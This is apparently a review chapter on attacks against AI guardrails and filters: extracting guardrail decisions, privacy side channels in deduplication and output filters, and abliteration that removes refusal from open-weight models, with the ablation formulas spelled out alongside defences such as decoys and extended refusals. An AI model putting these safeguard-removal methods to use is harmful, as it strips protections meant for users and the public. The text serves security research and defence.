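Rate limits work best against bulk copying. AVHunter probed about 120,000 malicious files at 67 queries each, or roughly eight million queries per product. If an online service allowed 1,000 queries a day, one account would have needed 22 years to send them. The same limit would not prevent someone from probing a single file, and AP-Test needs only 50 prompts for each candidate guardrail. An attacker who wants to get one request through can often stay within limits that ordinary customers would accept.

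A provider has to notice an attacker before it can ban the account. With a guardrail that flags 0.05% of traffic, as Anthropic's does, an ordinary customer sees one block in about 2,000 requests, so an account with 40 blocks in 50 requests stands out. An attacker who spread those 50 requests across 50 accounts would not stand out, and a legitimate security researcher may look much like an attacker. AP-Test is also fairly hard to notice until it succeeds, because prompts built for the wrong guardrail rarely cause a refusal.

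Operators can monitor the content of queries as well as their number. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) sorts defences into those that inspect queries, those that alter the model's responses and those that examine suspected copies afterwards. It also notes that an attacker can paraphrase the altered responses before training on them, which may remove any hidden mark. Altering responses is even harder when a guardrail returns only a verdict, because the operator can't hide a mark in the word "blocked" and can change the verdict only by giving a wrong one.

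Operators can also reveal less by leaving the numerical score, policy category or reason out of each answer. Research on simpler models supports this. *Cutpurse* (2026), which studies models that work on tables of data, reviews evidence that explanations of individual decisions leak information about a model's structure. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) notes that counterfactual explanations, which tell people what change to their input would have produced a different decision, increase transparency and trust but also expose the model. Without these details, however, honest users can't tell why the system blocked them or how to rephrase. Withholding them also slows attackers without stopping them, since AVHunter succeeded with yes-or-no answers.

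*Signature Knowledge Shielding* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the AVHunter team, tries to make a scanner's verdicts harder to interpret. It adds extra patterns to the scanner, which flags a file if either an original signature or one of the extra patterns matches. Someone probing the file then sees many additional verdict changes unrelated to the original signature. In a version built on ClamAV, this multiplied the number of queries needed by up to 283, with 0.09% additional false positives. At that maximum, AVHunter's average of 67 queries per file would rise to almost 19,000.

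It is an open question whether something similar would work for language, where the drawbacks could be greater. In the earlier example of a million requests, wrongly blocking an extra 0.09% would stop about 900 more harmless requests, nearly tripling the number that Anthropic's later classifier would block.

Frequent retraining is meant to make a copy go out of date. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* recommends changing a guardrail's policies over time, monitoring users, and withholding answers from suspicious ones, but it did not test any of these defenses. In antivirus software, the average agreement between seven products and AVHunter's copies fell only from 97.5% to 95.9% over seven months of regular updates. The researchers used the same files throughout, and updates mostly add protection against new threats, so the old verdicts were unlikely to change. Retraining a language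 guardrail may alter more of its decisions, but its developer will want to keep the correct ones, and a copy that has learned those will stay accurate on them. To mislead the attacker, the new version has to differ on borderline requests, where it's also hardest to tell whether a changed verdict is an improvement.

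## What do filters and refusals reveal about hidden data?

Copying a guardrail reveals its decision rule. Some guardrails also consult private data, such as a model's training text, other customers' queries or a list of names, and an outsider can learn about that data from what the guardrail blocks. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) call this a privacy side channel in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*. An attacker who probes a component around the model learns significantly more about the model's training data or users' queries than they could from the model alone. That comparison is close to the removal test, so the attacks in their study count as new exposure.

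Most of these attacks are forms of membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Membership can be sensitive in itself, for instance if all the records came from patients with one disease. Almost any record an attacker might ask about is not in the data, so researchers judge these attacks by how many members they find while wrongly flagging very few non-members. Showing that a record was absent is easier, because models seldom make mistakes on their training examples. A mistake therefore suggests that the model never saw the example.

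### Where a privacy proof stops

The strongest defence against membership inference is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result. Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, give the standard definition. A randomised training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in exactly one record, and any set O of possible results,

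P[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ.

The privacy budget ε limits how far the two probabilities may differ, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. With ε = 1, one record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. If δ is 0.00001, an attacker who wrongly labels one outsider in 10,000 as a member can correctly identify at most about three members in 10,000. Developers often use an algorithm called DP-SGD, which limits each example's influence on every training step and adds random noise.

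The proof covers only the training process, from the input dataset to the finished model. *Privacy and Accuracy-Aware AI/ML Model Deduplication* (2025) notes that it extends to later processing of the model's output only if that processing does not depend on the data. A filter that looks up the training text before releasing an answer breaks this condition. A filter that cleans the data before training causes a different problem, because one person's record can affect whether another's is kept.

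### Removing duplicates

Models are much more likely to memorise text or images that appear repeatedly in their training data, so most developers of large models remove duplicates before training. Suppose an attacker has a copy of Ana's photo, a, and wants to know whether she contributed it to a dataset. The attacker adds b, a near-copy with a false label. Other people contributed c and d, and the filter deletes every record that has a near-duplicate.

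| Records collected | Records used for training |
|---|---|
| b, c, d | b, c, d |
| a, b, c, d | c, d |

The model never trains on Ana's photo in either case, but the attacker can still find out whether it was in the data before filtering. If the finished model gives b its false label, it must have trained on b, so Ana's photo was absent. If it doesn't, her photo was probably present and caused the filter to delete b.

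The formal guarantee could still hold here, because the two training sets differ in only one record. But the attacker can add a second copy, e, that resembles a but not b. The filter then keeps both copies if Ana's photo is absent and deletes both if it is present. Changing one record in the collected data now changes two in the training data, and the proof only covers a change of one.

More copies widen the gap. Image filters often convert each picture into a list of numbers and treat two pictures as duplicates if their lists have a similarity of at least, say, 0.9. An attacker can make copies that each have a similarity of 0.9 to the target but differ from it in separate directions. Their similarity to each other is then 0.9², or 0.81, so the filter removes none of them unless the target is also in the dataset.

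Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photos. They chose 250 targets and trained each model on a random half of the collection plus the attacker's copies. The table gives the share of training-set members that the best attack identified while wrongly labelling one non-member in 10,000 as a member.

| What the filter does | Copies inserted per target | Members identified |
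|---|---|---|
| No filter | 8 | 6.3% |
| Deletes all exact duplicates | 1 | 98.0% |
| Keeps one of each set of exact duplicates | 1 | 40.9% |
| Keeps one of each set of near-duplicates | 8 | 90.4% |

Keeping one record from each set of duplicates helps against a single exact copy, because the attacker's copy survives half the time. It helps much less against eight near-copies, because at most one of them can survive when the target is present.

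The researchers then inserted 256 near-copies of one photo, removed duplicates and trained with DP-SGD. From the success of their attack, they calculated the smallest possible privacy budget (ε) for the whole system. When the proven ε was 1, the real value was at least 7.5, and when the proven ε was 3, the real value was at least 22. At an ε of 7.5, one record can make a result up to 1,800 times as likely. The proof is correct, but it applies only to the filtered data, and Ana's privacy depends on the data as collected.

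An attacker needs a copy of the target record and a way to add other records to the training data. The near-copy attack also requires a fairly good idea of the filter's threshold. These requirements rule out many outsiders, although anyone can publish images that a company may later collect from the web. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates, because repeated data leaks much more and differential privacy gives poor protection to records that appear many times. That seems right for most developers, who are certain to have duplicates but may never face such an attack.

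Defences against poisoned training data can leak in the same way if they remove records that look alike. In federated learning, participants train a shared model on their own devices and send in only their updates. A defence called FoolsGold reduces the influence of participants whose updates are too similar, since they may be one attacker using several names. The researchers joined such a system with photos showing the same person as their target's photos, and watched whether the model learned from them. If the model didn't learn from them, the target was probably taking part. They were right 85% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a well-informed attacker who did not use this signal. The test had only five ordinary participants and ten runs, so the exact figures are rough.

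### Blocking memorised text

Developers have good reason to filter what a model writes. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) found that language models are still prone to revealing birthdays, email addresses and home addresses. One kind of filter checks the model's output against its training text and blocks any run of, say, 20 tokens that appears in both.

Any run of that length that gets through such a filter cannot have been in the training text. A missing passage is harder to interpret, since the model may have had no reason to write it. Debenedetti and colleagues solved this by making the passage so predictable from the prompt that a capable model would almost certainly write it. If it still didn't appear, the filter had probably blocked it.

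The researchers tried the method on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with a filter of this kind whose workings GitHub had not published. They tested it with code from a popular open-source project whose changes are dated. Some older code passed the filter, which suggests that the filter matched text loosely or had incomplete data. All code written after October 2021 passed, so the researchers concluded that GitHub had last collected training data that month, the same cutoff as other OpenAI models of the time. The test harmed nobody because the code was public, but it showed that a commercial product's filter can reveal information about its training data.

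A second experiment shows that a filter could leak private text. The researchers built a filter for GPT-Neo, a family of open language models, and added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to the filter's list. The models had never trained on these keys, so any leak had to come from the filter. The attack started from the standard header that opens every such key and recovered about 90% of the keys in full.

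The attack worked because the filter let an attacker confirm a key in small steps. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), a study of a related leak, compares how many requests different goals require. Confirming one guess takes one request, and picking the right answer from a list takes at most one request per candidate. The number of requests needed to reconstruct unknown text normally grows exponentially with its length. A 512-character key with 64 possible characters in each place has 64⁵¹² possible values, far too many to try. But the filter reacted to each run of 20 tokens, so an attacker who knew the first 19 had to guess only the next one. The total number of guesses was therefore the sum of the guesses at each step, not their product.

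The attack needed about 340,000 queries per key, so rate limits would slow it, as they slow bulk copying. They do little against someone who only wants to check whether one known document was in the training data.

### Comparing users' queries

To catch attackers who use many accounts, operators can compare queries across all customers' accounts, but then one customer's query can affect what happens to another's.

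Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence against attackers, who often send a classifier many slightly altered versions of one picture. The defence stores a rough fingerprint of every image sent and rejects images similar to earlier ones. The researchers submitted 1,000 images as ordinary users, then submitted those again along with 1,000 new ones. The defence rejected all of the repeated images and none of the new ones, so an attacker could tell exactly which of them users had already sent. A model on its own could not have revealed this information because it keeps no record of earlier queries.

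The attacker has to guess what the other person sent, which is difficult for a holiday photo but easy for a leaked document that a journalist might be checking. Services that identify AI-written text by storing everything a model has written can leak information in the same way, because anyone can submit a passage and learn whether the model produced it for someone else.

Input processing can also leak hidden data, though extracting it takes more effort. Before a language model reads text, a tokenizer divides it into tokens from a vocabulary that developers derive from training data. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, includes some Reddit usernames. The researchers recovered the vocabulary by testing how much text fitted into the model's limited input window, but this took about 820 million queries. Such a leak is a privacy risk mainly if a developer builds the vocabulary from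 sensitive data such as medical records.

### Blocked names in ChatGPT

In late 2024, ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer, and users had to open a new chat to continue (Cuthbertson, 2024, *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*). Willison (2024) listed five more names that had the same effect and noted that OpenAI's API was unaffected, which suggests that the cause lay outside the model. A news report archived by the AI Incident Database attributed the errors to a hard-coded filter on ChatGPT's output. IFLScience found that ChatGPT would write "David Meyer", which is consistent with a filter that matches exact spellings.

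People quickly began to work out what the names had in common. One belonged to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had settled with OpenAI out of court after ChatGPT invented damaging claims about him. According to Willison, many of the others had also complained of defamation. ZME Science reported that another, Guido Scorza, had publicly mentioned a request under the European right to be forgotten, but cautioned that nobody had confirmed that this was why his name was blocked. The blocks probably protected people from false statements, but they also drew attention to who might have complained.

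The inference could also be wrong. Nobody could establish which David Mayer the filter was for, and that name soon worked again while the others stayed blocked. A commenter in *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer* linked to a *Guardian* report whose headline said OpenAI had called the block a glitch. Anyone who concluded that a David Mayer was in a legal dispute with OpenAI had very little evidence for it. Such a block shows that a name is on a list but not why, and people who share the name may attract suspicion for no reason.

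### Refusals that other users can detect

An attacker may be able to detect a refusal without seeing it. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) tested an attack in which someone who shares a computer with another customer measures how long that customer's answers take. A short refusal finishes sooner than a full answer, so the attacker may learn that the other customer asked for something forbidden.

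The results depended heavily on the model. The attack distinguished refusals from answers with 95.5% balanced accuracy on a very small Qwen model (guessing would score 50%). On a larger Qwen model it reached 65% to 82%, and only in two of three attempts. It was unreliable on Llama 3.1 8B and failed on Mistral-7B, which refused only 2 of 22 forbidden prompts and took as long to refuse as to answer. Refusing so rarely protected Mistral's customers from this leak, but it is not a good safety measure.

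The way a model behaves when guarding a secret can also help outsiders test guesses about that secret. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) found this with one current model in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*. They advise developers to keep secrets out of a model's instructions.

### Traces of unlearning

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a model so that there is nothing left to block. In machine unlearning, they train a finished model further so that it loses chosen material but keeps its other abilities. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) tested whether outsiders can detect unlearning. They made four language models unlearn hazardous material about biology and computer security, then trained a classifier to distinguish each altered model's answers from the original's.

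They used two methods of unlearning. RMU replaces the model's internal representation of hazardous text with meaningless numbers. NPO treats hazardous answers as bad examples and pushes the model away from its earlier behaviour. NPO changed even unrelated answers so much that the classifier was almost always right. RMU was harder to detect. On questions about the removed material, the classifier recognised RMU models at least 91% of the time, helped by the fact that some of their answers were gibberish. On general-knowledge questions, it recognised the largest RMU model 96% of the time but the smallest only 54%, which is close to guessing.

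These tests favour the attacker, who trained the classifier on answers from both versions of the same model, whereas an outsider usually has only the altered version. When the researchers used a classifier trained on one model to examine another, three of the four were right between 75% and 99% of the time, but the one trained on Llama 3.1 did little better than chance. All the classifiers also needed the model's internal activations, so they would rarely work on a hosted model.

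Detecting that a model has unlearned something does not show what it was, so in a further test Chen, Pal and colleagues used changes in the model's word probabilities to judge whether a given question concerned removed material. They were right more than 70% of the time on a set where half the questions did. For hazardous biology this reveals little, since a developer may well announce that it removed the subject. It would matter more if a company had removed facts about one person at that person's request, because confirming the removal might reveal the request. The experiments did not cover that case, and removing a few facts may leave a much weaker trace than removing a whole subject.

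### Recovering images from hashes

Platforms recognise known abusive images by comparing perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. The US service Take It Down lets people report intimate images taken of them when they were under 18. The person's device computes the hash and sends only that to the service, which shares it with platforms. The service told users that nobody could recreate an image from its hash.

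Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) challenged this in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*. They trained an image generator on 1,000 celebrity portraits paired with their hashes, which took about 86 hours on a graphics processor from 2015. The generator then produced an approximate face from only the hash of a new portrait. The published examples often match the original's hair, face shape and some of the background. The method worked to some degree on all four hash types they tested, including PDQ, which Take It Down uses, and Microsoft's PhotoDNA.

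The reconstructed images are more striking than their scores. To score a reconstruction, the researchers hashed it and counted how many bits matched the hash of the original. Images recovered from PDQ hashes matched 55% to 66% of the bits on average, depending on which hash they used for scoring. The researchers interpret even a 50% match as recovering half of the image's features, but two random strings of bits also agree about half the time. All the pictures were portraits, so any plausible face would match some of the bits. The scores would mean more alongside the scores of randomly chosen celebrity portraits.

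The study is good evidence that a hash contains visual information about its image, and that the service's promise was therefore too strong. It does not show that a stranger could identify a person from a PDQ hash, and the researchers did not test pictures of whole bodies. Better generators and more training data would probably improve the results, so it makes sense to protect hashes almost as carefully as the images. Anyone who obtains the hashes is a potential threat, including the service itself, which *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) treats as a possible attacker.

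Hawkes and colleagues recommend private set intersection, a cryptographic method that would let a platform learn which reported hashes match its images and nothing about the rest. Existing versions are slow for platforms that store billions of images, and the researchers knew of none that suited this arrangement. In the meantime, they suggest that people report mainly images that are already online or likely to appear soon. That advice has a serious drawback, because reporting an image early is the only way to block its first upload.

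### Defences and what they cost

The most reliable defence is a filter that does not use the private data. Cryptographic keys have a recognisable format, so a filter can block anything that looks like one. It blocks newly invented keys as well as those in the training data, so a block does not reveal whether a key was in that data. Under the post-processing rule of differential privacy, such a filter uses none of the privacy budget. However, it also blocks harmless example keys in programming lessons, and it cannot protect novels or most personal names because they have no special format.

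If a filter needs a private list, the operator can make its refusals less informative. The commenter who discussed the ChatGPT names recommended "Glomarizing", or giving the same answer whether or not there is something to hide. Using one message for every kind of error would help, but people could still see which names triggered it. To hide a list of 100 names, the operator would have to block other names too. With 900 decoys, a blocked name would have only a 10% chance of being on the real list, but the system would fail on 900 names it had no other reason to block. Response times can also reveal refusals, so the operator would have to delay each refusal until a normal answer would have finished, which makes users wait.

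Matching by similarity can make a filter leak less or more than exact matching. An exact filter is easy to avoid with a spelling change and gives a clear signal about each entry. A looser filter makes that signal less clear, as the ambiguous results for Copilot's older code show, but it blocks more harmless text. When the private data consists of other users' queries, a looser filter helps the attacker, who can confirm a guess that is only roughly right. Loose matching also strengthened the attack on duplicate removal, because one photo could cause the filter to delete many others.

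The operator of a query filter can keep a separate history for each customer. *Governing the KV Cache* recommends a similar separation for the shared memory that speeds up language models, where it removes the signal entirely. Separation does more harm to a security filter, which can no longer recognise one attacker behind many accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest rejecting a query only after a random number of similar ones, but they did not test this, and it would let attackers make some similar queries before any are rejected.

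Privacy accounting for the whole pipeline means including the filter in the proof. Hu and colleagues calculated how much duplicate removal adds for several private algorithms. For one that adds noise to a single published result, and under simplifying assumptions, the total budget is at most

ε(1 + p),

where p is twice the size of the largest group of near-duplicates. If no group has more than two records, the total is at most 5ε. A group of 257, the size in the attack on DP-SGD, would raise the limit to 515ε, which is useless as a guarantee. The researchers consider such extreme datasets unusual in practice. That is true of data that nobody has tampered with, but an attacker can create one deliberately.

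They also describe a way to keep the guarantee for every dataset. The system estimates how many records would have to change before the data became dangerous, adds random noise to that number, and stops without producing a model if the result is too low. Without the noise, the decision to stop could reveal someone's record. This check uses up some of the privacy budget. It also allows a different attack, in which someone inserts enough near-copies that the developer could be stopped from training a model at all.

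## How can refusal be removed from open-weight models?

Rate limits, hidden scores and separate query histories all depend on an operator who controls the system. An open-weight model has no such operator, because anyone can download its parameters, or weights, and run or edit the model themselves. The developer can recommend an input filter, but users can leave it out. The refusal training is part of the weights, and a small edit to them, called abliteration, can remove much of it. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) notes that many models edited this way are available on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

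### The refusal direction

At each token, every layer of a language model takes in a list of thousands of internal numbers, called activations, and adds to their values. This list defines a point in a space with one dimension per number, and the refusal direction is an arrow in that space. Moving the activations along this arrow makes the model more likely to refuse, and removing their component along it makes refusal less likely.

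Researchers usually estimate this direction by running the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones and subtracting the averages:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to any one request, such as its topic, and leaves what consistently separates the two groups. In a toy model with only two activations, if harmful requests average (5, 4) and harmless ones (1, 4), the difference r is (4, 0). Dividing r by its length gives r̂ = (1, 0), a vector of length 1 in the same direction.

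Ablation removes whatever part of an activation x lies along that direction:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx).

The term r̂ᵀx measures how far x extends along r̂. For x = (3, 4) it is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, so x′ = (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). The first number, which carried the refusal signal, is now 0, and the second is unchanged.

That calculation has to run every time the model produces a token. The same result can be built permanently into the weights. If W is a matrix through which a layer adds to the activations, the matching edit is

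W′ = W − r̂(r̂ᵀW).

In the toy model, this edit sets the top row of W to zero, so the layer can no longer add anything to the first number. In general, a layer contributes Wz for some input z. After the edit, it contributes W′z = Wz − r̂(r̂ᵀWz), which is the ablation formula applied to Wz. Editing every matrix that writes to the activations is therefore equivalent to ablating the activations directly. The edited model is an ordinary file that anyone can share and run without special software.

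Arditi, Obeso and colleagues introduced this edit in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They studied 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and estimated r for each from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Ablating the direction made the models refuse far less often and give unsafe answers.

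The researchers also did the reverse. They added r to the activations while the models read 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those too. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga might be dangerous. (This experiment needs access to the running model; outsiders who want a deployed system to refuse its users have to use other means.)

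Removing the direction suppresses refusal and adding it produces refusal, so the direction very likely has a causal role. Either result alone would be weaker evidence, because ablation might have damaged something that refusal relies on, and adding a large vector might have confused the models. It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing with a simple name.

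The edit did little other damage. Scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed within the margin of error for all but two models. Scores on TruthfulQA fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points for the largest model in each family, perhaps because it includes questions about misinformation and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics that models refuse. Editing a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5 in computing.

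### One direction, several or a cone?

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to control refusal in the models they tested, but refusal could still occupy several directions. Suppose that in the toy model some harmful requests produce a signal along (1, 0) and others produce one along (0.8, 0.6). Removing the first direction reduces the second signal to (0, 0.6), which is 60% of its original strength. The model will still refuse those requests if later layers respond to a signal that weak. Otherwise, removing one direction is enough to stop refusal even though it spans two.

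Evidence from other languages supports the single-direction view. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 572 harmful prompts in each of 14 languages. Ablating a direction estimated only from English prompts made the models much more compliant in all the others. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, with compliance close to or above 90% in almost every language. The directions were nearly parallel, so the models do not seem to learn a separate form of refusal for each language.

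The same study found that a shared refusal direction does not guarantee equal protection across languages. Before any editing, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful prompts in English and 82.9% of them in Yoruba, because many harmful requests in Yoruba do not activate the direction. Models often failed to separate harmful from harmless prompts outside English, which Wang and colleagues argue weakens the refusal signal.

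Other researchers think refusal is more complex than a single direction. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, argue that it spans several closely related directions, because removing several suppressed refusal more effectively than removing one. According to Young's review, Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal "cones". A cone contains every direction that can be made by adding positive amounts of a few basic ones, so refusal would have a whole range of directions. The team also found that two directions at right angles can still affect each other, since later layers mix them.

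Young also cites contrary results. Joad and colleagues found several distinct refusal directions, but steering a model along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. In Llama-3-8B, one dominant direction governed refusal, and smaller ones, such as one for role-play, adjusted it.

Some of this disagreement arises because the studies address different questions. Refusal can occupy several dimensions even if removing one is enough to disable it, so, as Young also points out, a representation with many dimensions does not prove that an attacker must remove many. Most of these findings would fit one dominant direction alongside weaker related ones that matter more in some models than in others.

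Some newer methods adjust the weights by optimisation, without estimating a refusal direction, until the model's internal response to harmful prompts resembles its response to harmless ones. An attacker using such a method may not need to know the geometry of refusal, because the method can remove refusal whatever its geometry, as long as the adjustment is large enough to cover it.

### Are newer models harder to edit?

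The developer of one optimisation-based method claimed that removing a direction works easily on older models but is "woefully inadequate" on the latest generation. Young, who also tested the ten guardrail models described earlier, examined this claim in November 2026. The study used five pairs of open-weight models, each made up of an older and a newer release, with the same search budget and the same limit on how far an edit could change a model's behaviour. Young then used the safety judge WildGuard to count how many of 972 harmful prompts each edited model still refused. Only 44 of these prompts exactly or nearly matched a prompt in the dataset used to make and choose the edits.

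The table shows the refusal rate of the newer model minus that of the older one, in percentage points. A positive number means the newer model refused more.

| Older and newer model | Unedited | After direction-based removal (average) | After optimisation-based removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
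| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The OLMo pair best supports the developer's claim, but the newer model's apparent resistance depended on the attack. After one direction-based method, the newer model still refused 65.0% of the prompts, compared with 3.6% for the older model. After the optimisation-based method, the newer model refused 10.8% and the older one 13.3%.

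Gemma-4-31B shows the same dependence on method even more clearly. The model refused 89.3% of the prompts before any edit, 90.1% after the basic difference-in-means edit, and 0.6% after the optimisation-based method. An auditor who had tried only the difference-in-means edit would have reported that the model was very robust.

Some of this resistance may be an unintended effect of the models' architecture. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale each layer's output, which lets part of the removed direction back into the activations. When Young corrected one removal method for this, refusal on Gemma-4-31B fell by a further 19.9 points, but the model's average score on five capability tests also fell by 21.4 points. The correction made little difference to the gap between the two OLMo models.

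The numbers are less certain than they look in the table. All the optimisation-based results, and the direction-based results for the four larger pairs, rest on one run per model. Young repeated the direction-based runs only for the small Qwen pair, where a second random starting point changed refusal by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2, and reduced the +14.2 in the last row to zero. Young estimated this random variation in two ways, and only the OLMo increase after direction-based removal could be distinguished from it under both estimates.

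The results also depended on the choice of prompts. Young compiled 200 of the 972 prompts from collections of requests for malicious code. After direction-based removal, the newer Gemma refused these 49.3 points more often than the older one, but it refused the public prompts 6.8 points less often. The paired models also differ in size and architecture, so Young cannot attribute differences in refusal to newer safety training.

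A limited search budget makes the models look more robust than they are. Other people had already published edited versions of some of the models, and one version of Qwen3.8-27B refused only 1.4% of the prompts, while Young's best version refused 14.0%. The study therefore gives an upper limit on how much refusal remains after a determined attack.

No human checked the judge's labels, and not every non-refusal is harmful. A second classifier rated about 75% of the non-refusals in the four larger pairs as harmful. Text that an edit has badly damaged is even harder to score. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) found that two standard safety judges err in opposite directions on such text.

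### Training refusal to survive the edit

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that refusal is easy to remove because models learn to refuse in short, nearly identical sentences, which would give all refusals a concentrated internal signature. The researchers trained three small models on 4,289 harmful prompts paired with longer answers. Each answer contained a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason for it. They also included 5,711 ordinary instructions to keep the models useful.

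| Share of harmful prompts refused | Original model | Original, abliterated | Extended refusals | Extended refusals, abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 20.7% | 100% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100% | 96.7% |

Abliteration also did more damage to the other abilities of the models with extended refusals. It lowered the score of the Llama model with extended refusals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 46.4 to 41.8, while the original Llama model lost less than a point. This fits the idea that the longer answers tie refusal more closely to the rest of the model.

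However, the study compared its models with the originals, which had not been trained on the 4,289 additional refusal examples. Some of the benefit may come from the extra safety training rather than the length of the answers. Comparison with a model trained on the same number of short refusals would have settled this. The attack also removed only one direction at a time, so the study did not test attackers who remove several or use optimisation.

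Another defense is adversarial training, in which the developer ablates the refusal direction during training and rewards the model for refusing anyway. Young reports that this cut the success of ablation on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10% in one study, and that a related method, which ablates the direction at random moments, reduced attack success by about 95%. In one model with 7 billion parameters, adversarial training moved refusal to an earlier layer but did not spread it across more directions.

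### Hiding the target with decoys

Both of those defences require retraining every new model. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) leave the refusal mechanism alone and interfere with the attacker's attempt to find it. They rewrite a few neurons that contribute little to the model so that they respond when a request moves the activations along the refusal direction. These neurons then add a large signal at right angles to the refusal direction. The signal appears mostly on harmful requests, so it dominates the difference between the two averages.

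In the toy model, the true difference is (4, 0). If the decoy adds (0, 12) to harmful requests, the attacker's estimate becomes (4, 12), which points about 72 degrees away from the refusal direction. An attacker who ablates that estimate removes mostly the decoy. The researchers prove that the estimate can overlap with the true direction only up to a limit, which gets lower as the decoy gets stronger. Adding decoys took about two minutes on one GPU for each configuration tested.

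On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, standard ablation succeeded 85% of the time without decoys and 1.8% with them. The success rate of an automated tool that searches for effective weight edits fell from 88.7% to 18%. But an attacker who knows about decoys and keeps estimating and removing new directions succeeded 65% of the time in the worst case, and 58% of the time against the best of the retraining methods that Muhamed and colleagues tested. Success rates against the same protected model ranged from 1.8% to 65% depending on the attack, so a defence's headline figure means little unless the attack is also specified.

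The researchers assume that the attacker does not fine-tune the model and has no copy from before the decoys went in. The second assumption excludes every model whose original weights are already public, including the Llama model in the experiment. Decoys could help with a future release, as long as the developer never publishes an unprotected version.

Tamper-resistant training aims to make a model's safeguards survive an attacker who fine-tunes it on harmful examples. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that simple attacks with no fine-tuning could defeat such defences. According to Young's summary, the best of 96 abliteration attempts on Llama-3.1-8B had a success rate of 79% to 98%, compared with 99% with no defence.

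An attacker can remove some defences without changing the weights. Arditi and colleagues found that their edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers 22.6% of the time with its default system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) and 79.9% of the time without it. For Qwen 7B, the prompt made almost no difference. Anyone who runs an open-weight model at home can delete the system prompt, so the higher figure is the relevant one.

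Developers need to test a defence against several kinds of attack, including fine-tuning and optimisation, and against attackers who know how it works. Young recommends using at least one direction-based and one optimisation-based method, repeating runs, and drawing prompts from more than one source. Otherwise, developers can easily mistake a failed attack for a strong defence.

One defence in Young's review is to train the model to give false answers to most hazardous requests once someone has removed its refusals. This could waste an attacker's time, but it works only if the attacker can't tell true answers from false ones, and people with expertise often can.

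### Does refusal training make removal cheap?

On one view, abliteration only restores what safety training suppressed. The model learned chemistry and programming from its original training data, and refusal training taught it when not to use them. Young cites a study that found that a model trained with one common method kept its ability to write toxic text and only learned to bypass it. In another experiment, removing a single direction made the model far more willing to comply with unsafe requests (from 0.10 to 0.47) but hardly any better at a security task (from 0.46 to 0.50).

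If that is right, abliteration is not a source of new exposure under the removal test. Had the developer skipped refusal training and changed nothing else, the attacker would have had a model that didn't refuse from the start. Even a perfect edit gives the attacker no more than that.

Others think standard training makes refusal easier to remove than it has to be. Before abliteration, removing refusal usually meant fine-tuning a model on examples of harmful answers. Abliteration needs only harmful requests, and it works because refusal depends largely on a single direction in the model's activations. The results with extended refusals support this view, though the missing comparison weakens them. Young also cites a study of a small OLMo model in which training on refusals with more varied opening words made refusal harder to remove with a single direction.

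Both views can be true, since one concerns what the attacker ends up with and the other concerns how much work it takes. Refusal training still looks better than none, because it stops people who never edit a model and makes the others do some work. The compactness of refusal matters when a developer is choosing how to train it, but the gain from that choice is limited as long as attackers can fine-tune the model. Arditi and colleagues thought their method added only marginally to the risk because it was already well known that fine-tuning could undo a model's refusals.

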